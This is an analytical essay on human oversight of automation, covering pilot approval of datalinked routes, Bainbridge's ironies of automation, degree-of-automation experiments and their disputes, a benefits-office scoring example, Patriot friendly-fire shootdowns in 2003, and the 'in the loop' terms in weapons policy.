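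The single button saves a lot of typing, but it also lets a mistaken instruction from the ground enter the aircraft's route with hardly any human involvement. The National Research Council's panel recommended that messages affecting control of the aircraft never load automatically and that pilots actively choose to load them. Parasuraman and colleagues call the benefit of a manual last step "error trapping". A pilot keying in the route has another chance to notice that it leads to the wrong place.

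The experiments support this argument less than one might expect. In an early simulation at MIT, Chandra gave six transport pilots 60 faulty instructions. The most automated procedure seemed to make pilots miss more of them. But each way of presenting the instructions had its own fixed procedure, so the automation might not have been the cause.

Hahn and Hansman (1992) tried to separate the two in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*. Nine airline pilots flew simulated descents and received a mix of acceptable and faulty instructions. Some faulty instructions led into thunderstorms, and pilots caught 96% of these whatever the procedure. Others gave a wrong destination or sent the aircraft to a point on a different approach. Pilots caught 64% of these routing errors when the flight computer loaded the route automatically, but only 42% when they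 had to program it themselves.

That is the opposite of what error trapping predicts, and Parasuraman and colleagues cite the study as a caution about manual data entry. Hahn and Hansman suggest that typing took up attention pilots would otherwise have given to where the route went. Their evidence is thin, because the comparison rested on 52 errors, too few to confirm the difference statistically. The simulator's keypad unit also differed from the one the pilots knew, which may have put the manual procedure at a disadvantage.

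The same experiment gave firmer evidence that the way a new route is presented affects how well pilots recognise errors. When the route appeared as a line on the map, beside the weather radar, pilots recognised every thunderstorm error on first review, compared with 56% when they heard the instruction and 52% when they read it as text. Hahn and Hansman had started out thinking that awareness depends on how many times a pilot reviews an instruction, but came to think that the kind of review matters more.

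Requiring human approval was also a weak safeguard on its own. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents, each containing a conflict the pilots should have refused or corrected. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead.

Some of the conflicts lay in the instruction itself, such as an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft (Olson and Sarter, 1999, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). In others, the instruction was sound, but the automation carried it out in a way the pilot did not expect. Pilots did particularly badly with this second kind, and worst when the automation did more than they had expected. They had agreed to the instruction without being able to foresee everything the automation would do.

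Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, attributes the failures partly to poor feedback from the automation about its goals and actions. Poor detection was also associated with high trust in air traffic control and, less predictably, with low trust in the automation. The latter finding counts against the assumption that operators who are sceptical of automation are safe.

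A final approval step can still catch errors, but only if the person has something to compare the proposal with and enough time to compare them. Requiring the person to type or click doesn't provide either by itself. If a designer has to choose, the experiments support showing the consequences of a decision over making it laborious to approve.

### The suspended payment in four stages

The four-stage model fits the benefits office well. It describes the office more fully than the ten-level scale, which puts the whole arrangement at level 5 when the caseworker must approve each suspension.

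| Stage | What the software does | What it has settled before the caseworker reads the file |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Pulls travel records and matches them to claims | Which facts about the household reach her screen |
| Analysing it | Computes a risk score | How much each fact counts, and which cases look alike |
| Selecting a decision | Proposes suspension when the score passes 70 out of 100 | Which households she considers, and the answer she has to argue against |
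| Carrying it out | Stops the payment after she approves | Nothing, since the payment continues until she acts |

The caseworker formally makes every decision, but the earlier stages can still steer her. Suppose that 80 of the 200 households proposed for suspension one morning still live in the country, and that 60 of those 80 have a recent payslip in the tax records. If her screen shows the payslips, she can refuse 60 suspensions and will wrongly approve 20. If the software pulls only travel records, all 200 files show a flight out and no flight back. She then has no reason to treat any of them differently and, however honest and careful she is, may wrongly approve all 80, even though her authority is the same. HMRC's child benefit scheme had a similar problem when it moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, although the cause there was the order of the officials' work, not a filter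 on their screens.

Scoring can influence the caseworker less visibly. One household may score 85 because of strong evidence, such as a foreign address and a closed bank account, and another because many weak signs add up. If she sees only the number, she will probably treat the two households alike. She also sees the number before the details, so she reads the file looking for the reason it is high. And if a manager lowers the threshold from 70 to 60, more families come up for suspension the next morning, with no change in the caseworker's role or in any rule about human approval.

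Under the recommendations for air traffic control, the office would treat suspension as a risky decision. The software could suggest it, but the caseworker would have to carry it out herself, perhaps by entering the evidence she relied on. That would be a better safeguard than an "approve" button, provided the file holds the evidence she needs. The experiments with pilots suggest that this step alone would do little, and with 200 cases a day it might leave her less time to read the files.

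The recommendations are less protective at the first two stages, where they allow high automation if it is reliable. This is reasonable for a controller, because radar measures a physical position, pilots report by radio, and a false prediction usually becomes obvious within minutes. The caseworker has no second source of information about the household and may never learn that a score was wrong. For her, "reliable" also has to mean more than copying each travel record correctly, because a correct record of a flight out of Belfast still misleads if the family came home by road.

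The model allows for the remedy. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish highlighting from filtering because highlighting keeps the original data in view, and the FAA's standard recommends providing a way to check the information that goes into an automated system. In the benefits office, that would mean showing the caseworker the records behind the score, including those in the family's favour, and letting her open cases below the threshold. She might not have time to use any of this every day, but more time would not help her without it.

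Parasuraman and colleagues call their four stages a gross simplification of human information processing, since in most tasks the stages overlap in time and people move back and forth between perceiving and acting. Drawing the office's pipeline as four steps in a row simplifies it in much the same way. A high score may prompt the software to pull bank records, which change the score, and a caseworker who telephones the family has acted in order to acquire information. The boundaries between stages are also uncertain. The 1998 panel counted a priority score as part of acquiring information, while the later model would place it under analysis. And once the office proposes suspension for every household scoring above 70, whoever set that threshold has already made part of the decision.

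## Experiments on taking over from automation

According to the design procedure of 2000, high automation can weaken the awareness and skill people need to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The classic explanation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mostly about industrial plants.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to get rid of them. This designer automates every task that can be specified and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest. The remaining tasks tend to be the hard ones, because easy tasks are easier to automate. Automation also takes over the routine work that used to teach operators how the plant behaved.

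### Bainbridge's ironies

Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the situation calls for more skill than usual. A swinging gauge could then mean either a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction.

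Operators also forget knowledge they don't use. They need to know what the process is currently doing as well, and that takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for control. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so they need an alarm to alert them to problems. Bainbridge asked who would then notice if the alarm broke. In 1987 an airliner took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The system meant to warn the crew had failed, and only one person on board survived. Kaber and Endsley cite this crash as an out-of-the-loop failure. They also describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated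 for a failing engine, so the pilot was unaware of the problem until the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet.

Bainbridge thought that even a fully alert person might be unable to check a computer's decisions. The owner installs the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster. The person therefore cannot redo its decisions in time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the owner thought human judgement inadequate for the job, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

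She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. Failures of the automation should be obvious. If people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. Nobody should build a plant where a failure would develop within seconds, no automatic response was reliable enough, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She also suspected that the most reliable systems would need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

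Bainbridge inferred much of this from what psychologists knew about skill and memory, with support from scattered studies and some observation. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She could not say how large the loss was, or whether leaving people a bigger share of the work would reduce it. Researchers studied both questions in the 1990s.

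### Two laboratory experiments

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, an older kind of AI program that reasons from rules, to help with it. When the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this slowing was associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought its most likely cause was that people had gone from working out answers to reading them.

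Endsley and Kaber then compared all ten levels of their own scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), with 30 participants. The 1997 article by Kaber and Endsley appears to describe the same experiment, in which 30 university students played a computer game. Boxes of different sizes and colours moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Players earned rewards for eliminating boxes before they arrived and penalties for those that got through. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so players needed a strategy.

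Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times at random intervals and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the game froze three times while the experimenters asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

While the automation worked, players did best at the levels called "action support" and "batch processing". At these levels the player decided which boxes to go for, and the computer either helped eliminate them or eliminated them on its own. After the automation failed, players recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them.

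Other results fit Bainbridge's account less well. When the computer chose which boxes to go for, performance improved only slightly, but players reported less workload and their situation awareness rose. Perhaps no longer having to choose let them pay more attention to the boxes, since the game had no other tasks. Performance was worse when the player and the computer both proposed strategies than when either did so alone.

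The game tested only part of taking over from automation. Players got control back for a fixed minute, so they didn't have to discover that the computer was making mistakes. In the accidents at Detroit and over the Pacific, the crews first got into trouble because they didn't know that anything was wrong.

### Eighteen experiments ranked by degree of automation

By the early 2010s there were enough such experiments to combine, and the main attempt was a meta-analysis of 18 studies published in 2014. It tested what Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. If the effect is real, more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails. They later defended the meta-analysis against its critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper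 Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

The experiments ranged from simple games to cockpit simulators, so the team needed a common measure of "more automation". They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, counting both level and stage. Software that recommends a manoeuvre therefore ranks above software that only predicts a conflict, and manual work ranks lowest. This rule cannot rank a system that automates analysis heavily against one that automates action lightly, but none of the 18 experiments included such a comparison.

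The team then ranked the conditions by their results, placing the better of two conditions higher if the difference was statistically significant and treating them as tied otherwise. Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from +1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete reversal.

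An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If performance improves with each increase in automation, all three pairs agree and tau is +1. If two agree and one is reversed, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or .333. If the two higher degrees tie and both beat the lowest, a correction for ties gives 2/√(3 × 2), or .816. Tau describes the order of the results, not their size, so a one-second delay and a complete collapse count the same if both are statistically significant.

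The meta-analysis averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
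| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

The evidence in the first row is solid: more automation generally helped while it worked. The harm after a failure is less certain. Five of the nine experiments found it, and the other four found no clear effect or a slight one in the opposite direction. For awareness, five of the eleven experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain, one of them in the box game of 1999.

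The published p-value for the workload result is just above the usual .05 threshold, but the result is probably weaker than that, because the test statistic printed with it, −1.284 for 12 experiments, corresponds to a p-value of about .11. In two of the experiments, workload was considerably higher with more automation.

#### The boundary between analysis and choice

The most useful finding for designers was that people tended to do worse on returning to manual work when the software had selected actions than when it had only analysed the situation. Six of the experiments compared both kinds of software. In those six, the average tau was .68 for performance while the automation worked and −.90 for the return to manual work, a much stronger negative correlation than the −.337 overall. The team's explanation was that choosing an action keeps a person in touch with the situation, much as people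 remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them.

The −.90 calls for caution, however, because only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The explanation also fits poorly with the box game, where awareness rose when the computer did the choosing. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis with a good mechanism, but two experiments give little support for a general rule.

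In the meta-analysis, each step up in automation seemed to improve routine performance but raise the risk of trouble after a failure. This contradicted the idea, encouraged by Endsley and Kiris's results, that a medium level of automation gives most of the benefit with few drawbacks. The meta-analysis therefore recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over is a serious concern.

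### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 studies used other participants. One used military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another gave serving personnel a futuristic task that only partly matched their experience. The third used air traffic controllers, and the fourth used airline pilots. Of the four, only the study of controllers measured a return to manual work, and its tau was zero.

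A zero here means that no difference reached significance, which is common in small experiments. Experiments with professionals tend to be small because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. The four studies therefore provide little evidence for or against the trade-off in skilled work.

Jamieson and Skraaning reported their main experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), although the sessions dated from 2002. Eight licensed crews worked in a simulator of a full nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. They used software that displays operating procedures and can carry out some of the steps. Each crew worked once by hand and once at each of three degrees of automation.

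A session began with a routine test of the system that relieves pressure in the reactor. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves over about half an hour, and one relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the valve was not in the position the procedure required. Later in the session, a new disturbance and then an automatic shutdown of the reactor involved the same valve again. The crew had to close a second valve quickly to stop the loss of coolant.

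The predicted trade-off did not appear. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how fast or how well they dealt with the fault. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, compare this with three other studies. In a French simulator, also in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. That result carries less weight because most participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software. In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track and found 17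 probable cases. After process experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

The remaining study, from 1998, raised doubts about the levels themselves. Specialists had designed six realistic scenarios and classed each as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm these classes from the simulator's records, using how often and how long controllers, protections and automatic programs were active and how often operators replaced them by hand. Different formulas ranked the scenarios differently, almost any classification was possible, and none matched the specialists' classes. Unless the level of automation can be established, a model that uses it to predict performance is of little use.

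### The dispute over the nuclear experiment

Wickens and colleagues welcomed a test with professionals but denied that it properly tested the trade-off. They made five objections of unequal strength.

One was that the trade-off concerns automation that breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas here a valve stuck and the software kept working as designed. An aid that helps crews manage faults might well improve their handling of a fault. This is partly fair, but the software did stop, and the crew had to carry on without it. Real automation also often fails this way, by working as designed in a situation its designers did not provide for. HMRC's data matching did so when it treated a flight out of Belfast as emigration.

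Wickens and colleagues' objection to the awareness measure is stronger. They argue that it partly captured general knowledge of the plant. After each session, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. An operator could know that a valve's position mattered without knowing whether the valve was open. If they are right, the experiment's most striking result, that awareness rose, is only weak evidence against the trade-off.

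The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could test whether more automation made failures worse, but not whether it helped crews during routine operation. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.

The crews' opinions conflicted with their performance. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the software and more out-of-the-loop difficulties, and both trends were statistically clear. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had downplayed these ratings. Ratings are weak evidence of performance, since operators may dislike software because it is unfamiliar. But licensed operators know their work, and they may have sensed a problem that an experiment with eight crews and a stuck valve could not reveal.

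Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To answer the objection about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They also noted that the meta-analysis had accepted some very indirect measures of awareness, such as failing to notice that the automation was wrong. That is a good reply to the criticism that their own measure was unusual, but it doesn't show that their measure was sound.

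Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often mention the same problems. The reports show that experienced crews sometimes lose track of automation, with terrible results. But they cannot show how the risk changes with the degree of automation, because nobody writes a report on the many occasions when a crew takes over without difficulty.

#### Better levels or no levels

Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber, who had helped to run the box game, accepted that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results and that laboratory tasks had moved too far from the problems of real designers. He proposed a finer-grained set of levels that would describe people's behaviour more closely and so predict it better, while Wickens defended the trade-off model.

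Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would make the predictions more accurate. They argued that models of levels depend on human performance data that researchers largely lack, and quoted a 1985 judgement that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". In their view, complex plants behave in ways that no table of levels can predict, and researchers would learn more by building prototypes and testing them in realistic conditions.

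The evidence supports them on prediction, because nobody can use a plant's level of automation to calculate how much longer its crew will need in an emergency. But their experiments don't rule out that automation makes professionals less able to take over, and Wickens and colleagues are right to call that question open.

Later research has continued to use levels without settling whether they predict how operators will perform. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) returns to automated procedures in a reactor emergency and gives participants a simultaneous second task, but it studies workload and trust. *Designing by Degree* (2026) uses levels to help designers discuss an uncrewed naval vessel. Its experts preferred a design with different levels at different stages of a decision to one with a uniform level. Their preference is evidence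 that levels help people discuss a design, which is a more modest use than predicting operators' performance.

### What carries over to office decisions

A benefits caseworker usually has more time to take over from automation than a pilot does. If the office's software crashes and each suspension needs her approval, payments continue while she opens the files herself. She may be slow at first, as people were when the expert system failed in the 1995 experiment, but a slow decision is seldom disastrous. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The figures for returning to manual work therefore have little bearing on her work, except where an outage would leave new claimants waiting for money.

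The experiments cover her more serious problem, software that keeps running and is wrong, less well. The meta-analysis counted following bad advice as a sign of lost awareness, but mixed it with other signs, and the combined result was only just significant. It can't be used to estimate how many wrongful suspensions she would let through at level 5 rather than level 4. The pilots who overlooked conflicts in the instructions they accepted are a closer comparison, although they too were short of time.

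Bainbridge's argument about the monitor applies almost unchanged to the office. Kaber and Endsley count a person who only accepts or rejects a computer's actions as out of the loop, though policy writers would call the same person "in" it. With 200 files a day, the caseworker can mostly judge only whether a recommendation looks acceptable. If she works through every case herself, checking the software becomes extra work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the work.

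The loss of skill also carries over to casework, though it takes years instead of minutes. A caseworker who learned to judge residence by telephoning families and reading payslips can recognise a weak recommendation, but her successor may have seen only recommendations. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An office could lose the same kind of experience without noticing, because its daily output would look the same.

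Her suggestion of some hands-on work in each shift is easier to follow in an office than in a power station. The caseworker could decide ten files a day with the score and recommendation removed, half of them proposed for suspension by the software and half taken from claims it had not flagged. This would keep her in practice and let the office see how often she reached a different answer on her own. If she suspended 60% of the proposed households without the recommendation and 95% of similar ones with it, the recommendation would be changing many of her decisions. Follow-up enquiries on the files where the answers differed could show whether she or the software was more often right.

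Planting false recommendations to keep her alert would be riskier. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if designers deliberately made it fail more often. A planted error she missed could also stop a real family's benefits payment, unless someone else caught it first.

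## Patriot missile batteries and the loop terms in weapons policy

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Unlike a wrongly suspended payment, these errors could not be reversed. Patriot is a ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, its software classifies it, and its launchers fire a missile to intercept it. Policy writers usually describe such weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, but these terms describe the two shots poorly.

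### Approval and veto on the same weapon

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. Hawley (2017) describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems, mostly as an Army psychologist.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are easier to misidentify. The mode also gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to direct each interception, so crews switched to automatic.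 The Army regarded the result as a triumph and came to rely on the mode, although some scientists disputed how many missiles Patriot had hit. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution, but by his own account it had no effect.

Patriot performed well against missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An error rate that looks tiny in a test can therefore make a large share of a crew's alarms false. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign were against friendly aircraft.

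### The Tornado

The missile hit the Tornado late on 22 March, Greenwich time, as the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence.

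The software already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the unanswered query was not independent evidence. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the air traffic around them. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

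The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Scharre (2016) states in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the operator authorised the shot. This fits the British account, in which the crew decided whether to engage. However, the Defense Science Board called the operating protocol in the campaign "largely automatic", and Hawley doesn't name this battery's mode. Perhaps the automatic setting covered only ballistic missiles, since Hawley refers to a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode" in the later incident. The operator probably approved the shot at the Tornado.

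### The F-16 and the F/A-18

About a day later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, destroying the radar but killing no one. The Defense Science Board counts this as a third friendly-fire incident. The battery launched no missile, so the decision to fire was the pilot's.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher engages the threat without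 a further order, and the first available one fired. As the missile neared its target's expected position, it switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Neither account gives the time available for the decision.

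| Incident | What people believed | What a person did | What would have happened if nobody had acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | An anti-radiation missile was attacking the battery | The crew launched | Probably no shot |
| F-16 | The Patriot battery was an enemy missile site | The pilot fired at its radar | No shot |
| F/A-18, according to Hawley | A ballistic missile was approaching | An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" | No shot, until the launchers were ready |
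| F/A-18, according to Central Command | A ballistic missile was approaching | The command centre ordered a launch | Probably no shot |

Hawley's version explains how the equipment could confuse a fighter with a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left open. But Hawley (2007) had earlier written, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, that the system misclassified the F/A-18, which is closer to Central Command's version. The Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes.

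Scharre writes that humans were in the loop for both shots, although he also says that the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in "auto-fire" mode. He is right in the sense that nothing could have fired without the officer's order, but on Hawley's account the officer never decided to shoot. The officer did not realise that the order changed the default from holding fire to firing. Commanders had added a step so that crews would have to approve a shot rather than veto it, but the same step also prepared the launchers.

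Even then, an operator could still abort the Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubted that they knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Would more human control have helped?

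Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's recommendation that Patriot give operators more control and move towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". If this had meant that no missile could launch without an order to fire, it might well have saved the F/A-18. It would have done little for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down probably had to approve the launch already.

The same advice, however, called for training on confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises, which was more relevant to the Tornado shootdown. The boards of inquiry had criticised training by rote drills, and Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. A crew that had practised on false alarms might have considered that the target could be a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, descending towards a Kuwaiti airbase.

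After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. This stopped the friendly fire, but it also more or less took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can request and receive approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending.

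Scharre draws a more favourable lesson about human involvement. He argues that people made mistakes in both shootings, but they also noticed that something was wrong with the system and stopped it. A fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the Tornado error whenever the same conditions arose, until it ran out of missiles. This is a good argument for keeping people able to halt a weapon, because they can limit the deaths that follow a first error, but it gives no reason to expect that an operator will catch the first error.

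### The definitions of 2012

The definitions that most writers on weapons cite come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts robotic weapons into three groups:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.
- A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
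- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch's term "fully autonomous weapon" also covers an on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. One of its examples of doubtful supervision is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The writer Peter Singer had observed that the operator has half a second to override the system. On the ten-level scale this still counts as a veto, although hardly anyone could use it in that time.

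Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) compares the terms used in the two documents. In the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages targets or types of target that a human operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself. The directive treats a human-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operator can step in and stop an engagement, as a kind of autonomous weapon rather than as a third class.

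The directive's categories match the loop terms only roughly, because "in the loop" depends on whether a person gives a command, while "semi-autonomous" depends on who chose the target. If an operator selects a type of target and leaves the weapon to find one, the weapon meets the directive's definition of semi-autonomous, but it is debatable whether the operator has given a command to fire at a particular object.

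The 2012 directive limited supervised autonomous weapons to local defence against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle, and barred them from selecting humans as targets. Autonomous weapons without supervision could use only non-lethal force, and only against objects. Anything beyond these limits needed approval from three senior officials, once before development and again before deployment. The department could waive many of the testing and training requirements if the military need was urgent.

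Patriot's automatic mode falls within the rule for local defence, since its intended targets are missiles. The shot that killed the F/A-18's pilot would also fall within the rule, and would count as an "unintended engagement" under the directive. A rule about intended targets limits what a designer may build but cannot guarantee what the weapon will hit. Human Rights Watch accepted lighter rules for defensive systems like these, reasoning that they carry out pre-programmed operations in structured surroundings. The sky over Iraq was much less structured, with thousands of friendly aircraft in it and some transponders not answering.

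For every category of weapon, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet this standard, which the directive did not specify. The department kept the standard when it reissued the directive in January 2023 but changed "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised".

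Formal US policy almost never uses the loop terms, except for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Where the loop is drawn

*What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card on AI ethics produced with the UK's defence research laboratory, illustrates the difficulty with the AMRAAM, a missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined region of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up a target and calculates how to hit it.

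The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but out of the loop if it covers only the final approach. Both descriptions are accurate, and the pilot does the same things in either case.

The F/A-18 was lost partly in that final stretch, when the Patriot missile's own seeker locked onto an aircraft that no one had chosen as a target. Even a person who carefully approved the launch would have been approving fire at a ballistic missile track. They would have approved the strike on the F/A-18 only in the sense that a pilot who consents to an instruction also consents to whatever the autopilot then does with it.

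The loop can also be defined more broadly to include the people who write a weapon's software and choose to deploy it. The British inquiry found that the software's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad because it was based on the many kinds in use worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq. Whoever set those criteria helped determine, long before the flight, that the system could mistake a descending Tornado for a missile. Under this definition, every weapon has a human in the loop, so the term no longer distinguishes one weapon from another.

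The terms can still be useful, but anyone who uses them has to name the decision, such as "launching a missile at this track". The card includes the same recommendation.

### For and against the terms

The loop terms are quick and exact when the decision is clear. Hawley uses "in the loop" for Patriot's semi-automatic mode and "on the loop" for supervised automatic operation, so an officer can tell from the term whether doing nothing will prevent the system from firing or allow it to fire. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" needed this information, which the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not have provided.

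Critics mostly object to what the terms lead people to assume. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, argues that a supervisor cannot grasp all the parts of a complex system or inspect its code while it runs. Leins and Kaspersen warn, as Bainbridge did, that people monitoring a system get bored and that skill fades as automation spreads. They add that the machine may act too fast for a person to challenge it, especially over a slow remote link, and that the "human" usually comes from a narrow group that may not represent those affected.

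The points about boredom and speed fit Patriot well. The general who asked for an inquiry into the crews' performance summed up their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But most of the seven points are objections to relying on a supervisor at all, and they would apply whatever phrase policy writers used.

Leins and Kaspersen contrast today's supervisors with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computer warning of five American missiles. Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and he was right, because satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. According to Scharre, Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, which gave him a reason for doubt that did not come from the computer. The Patriot crew had an unanswered query that the software had already taken into account,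 and a poor connection to anyone who knew more. Both Petrov and the crew were "in the loop" in that a person had to act before the warning had any effect.

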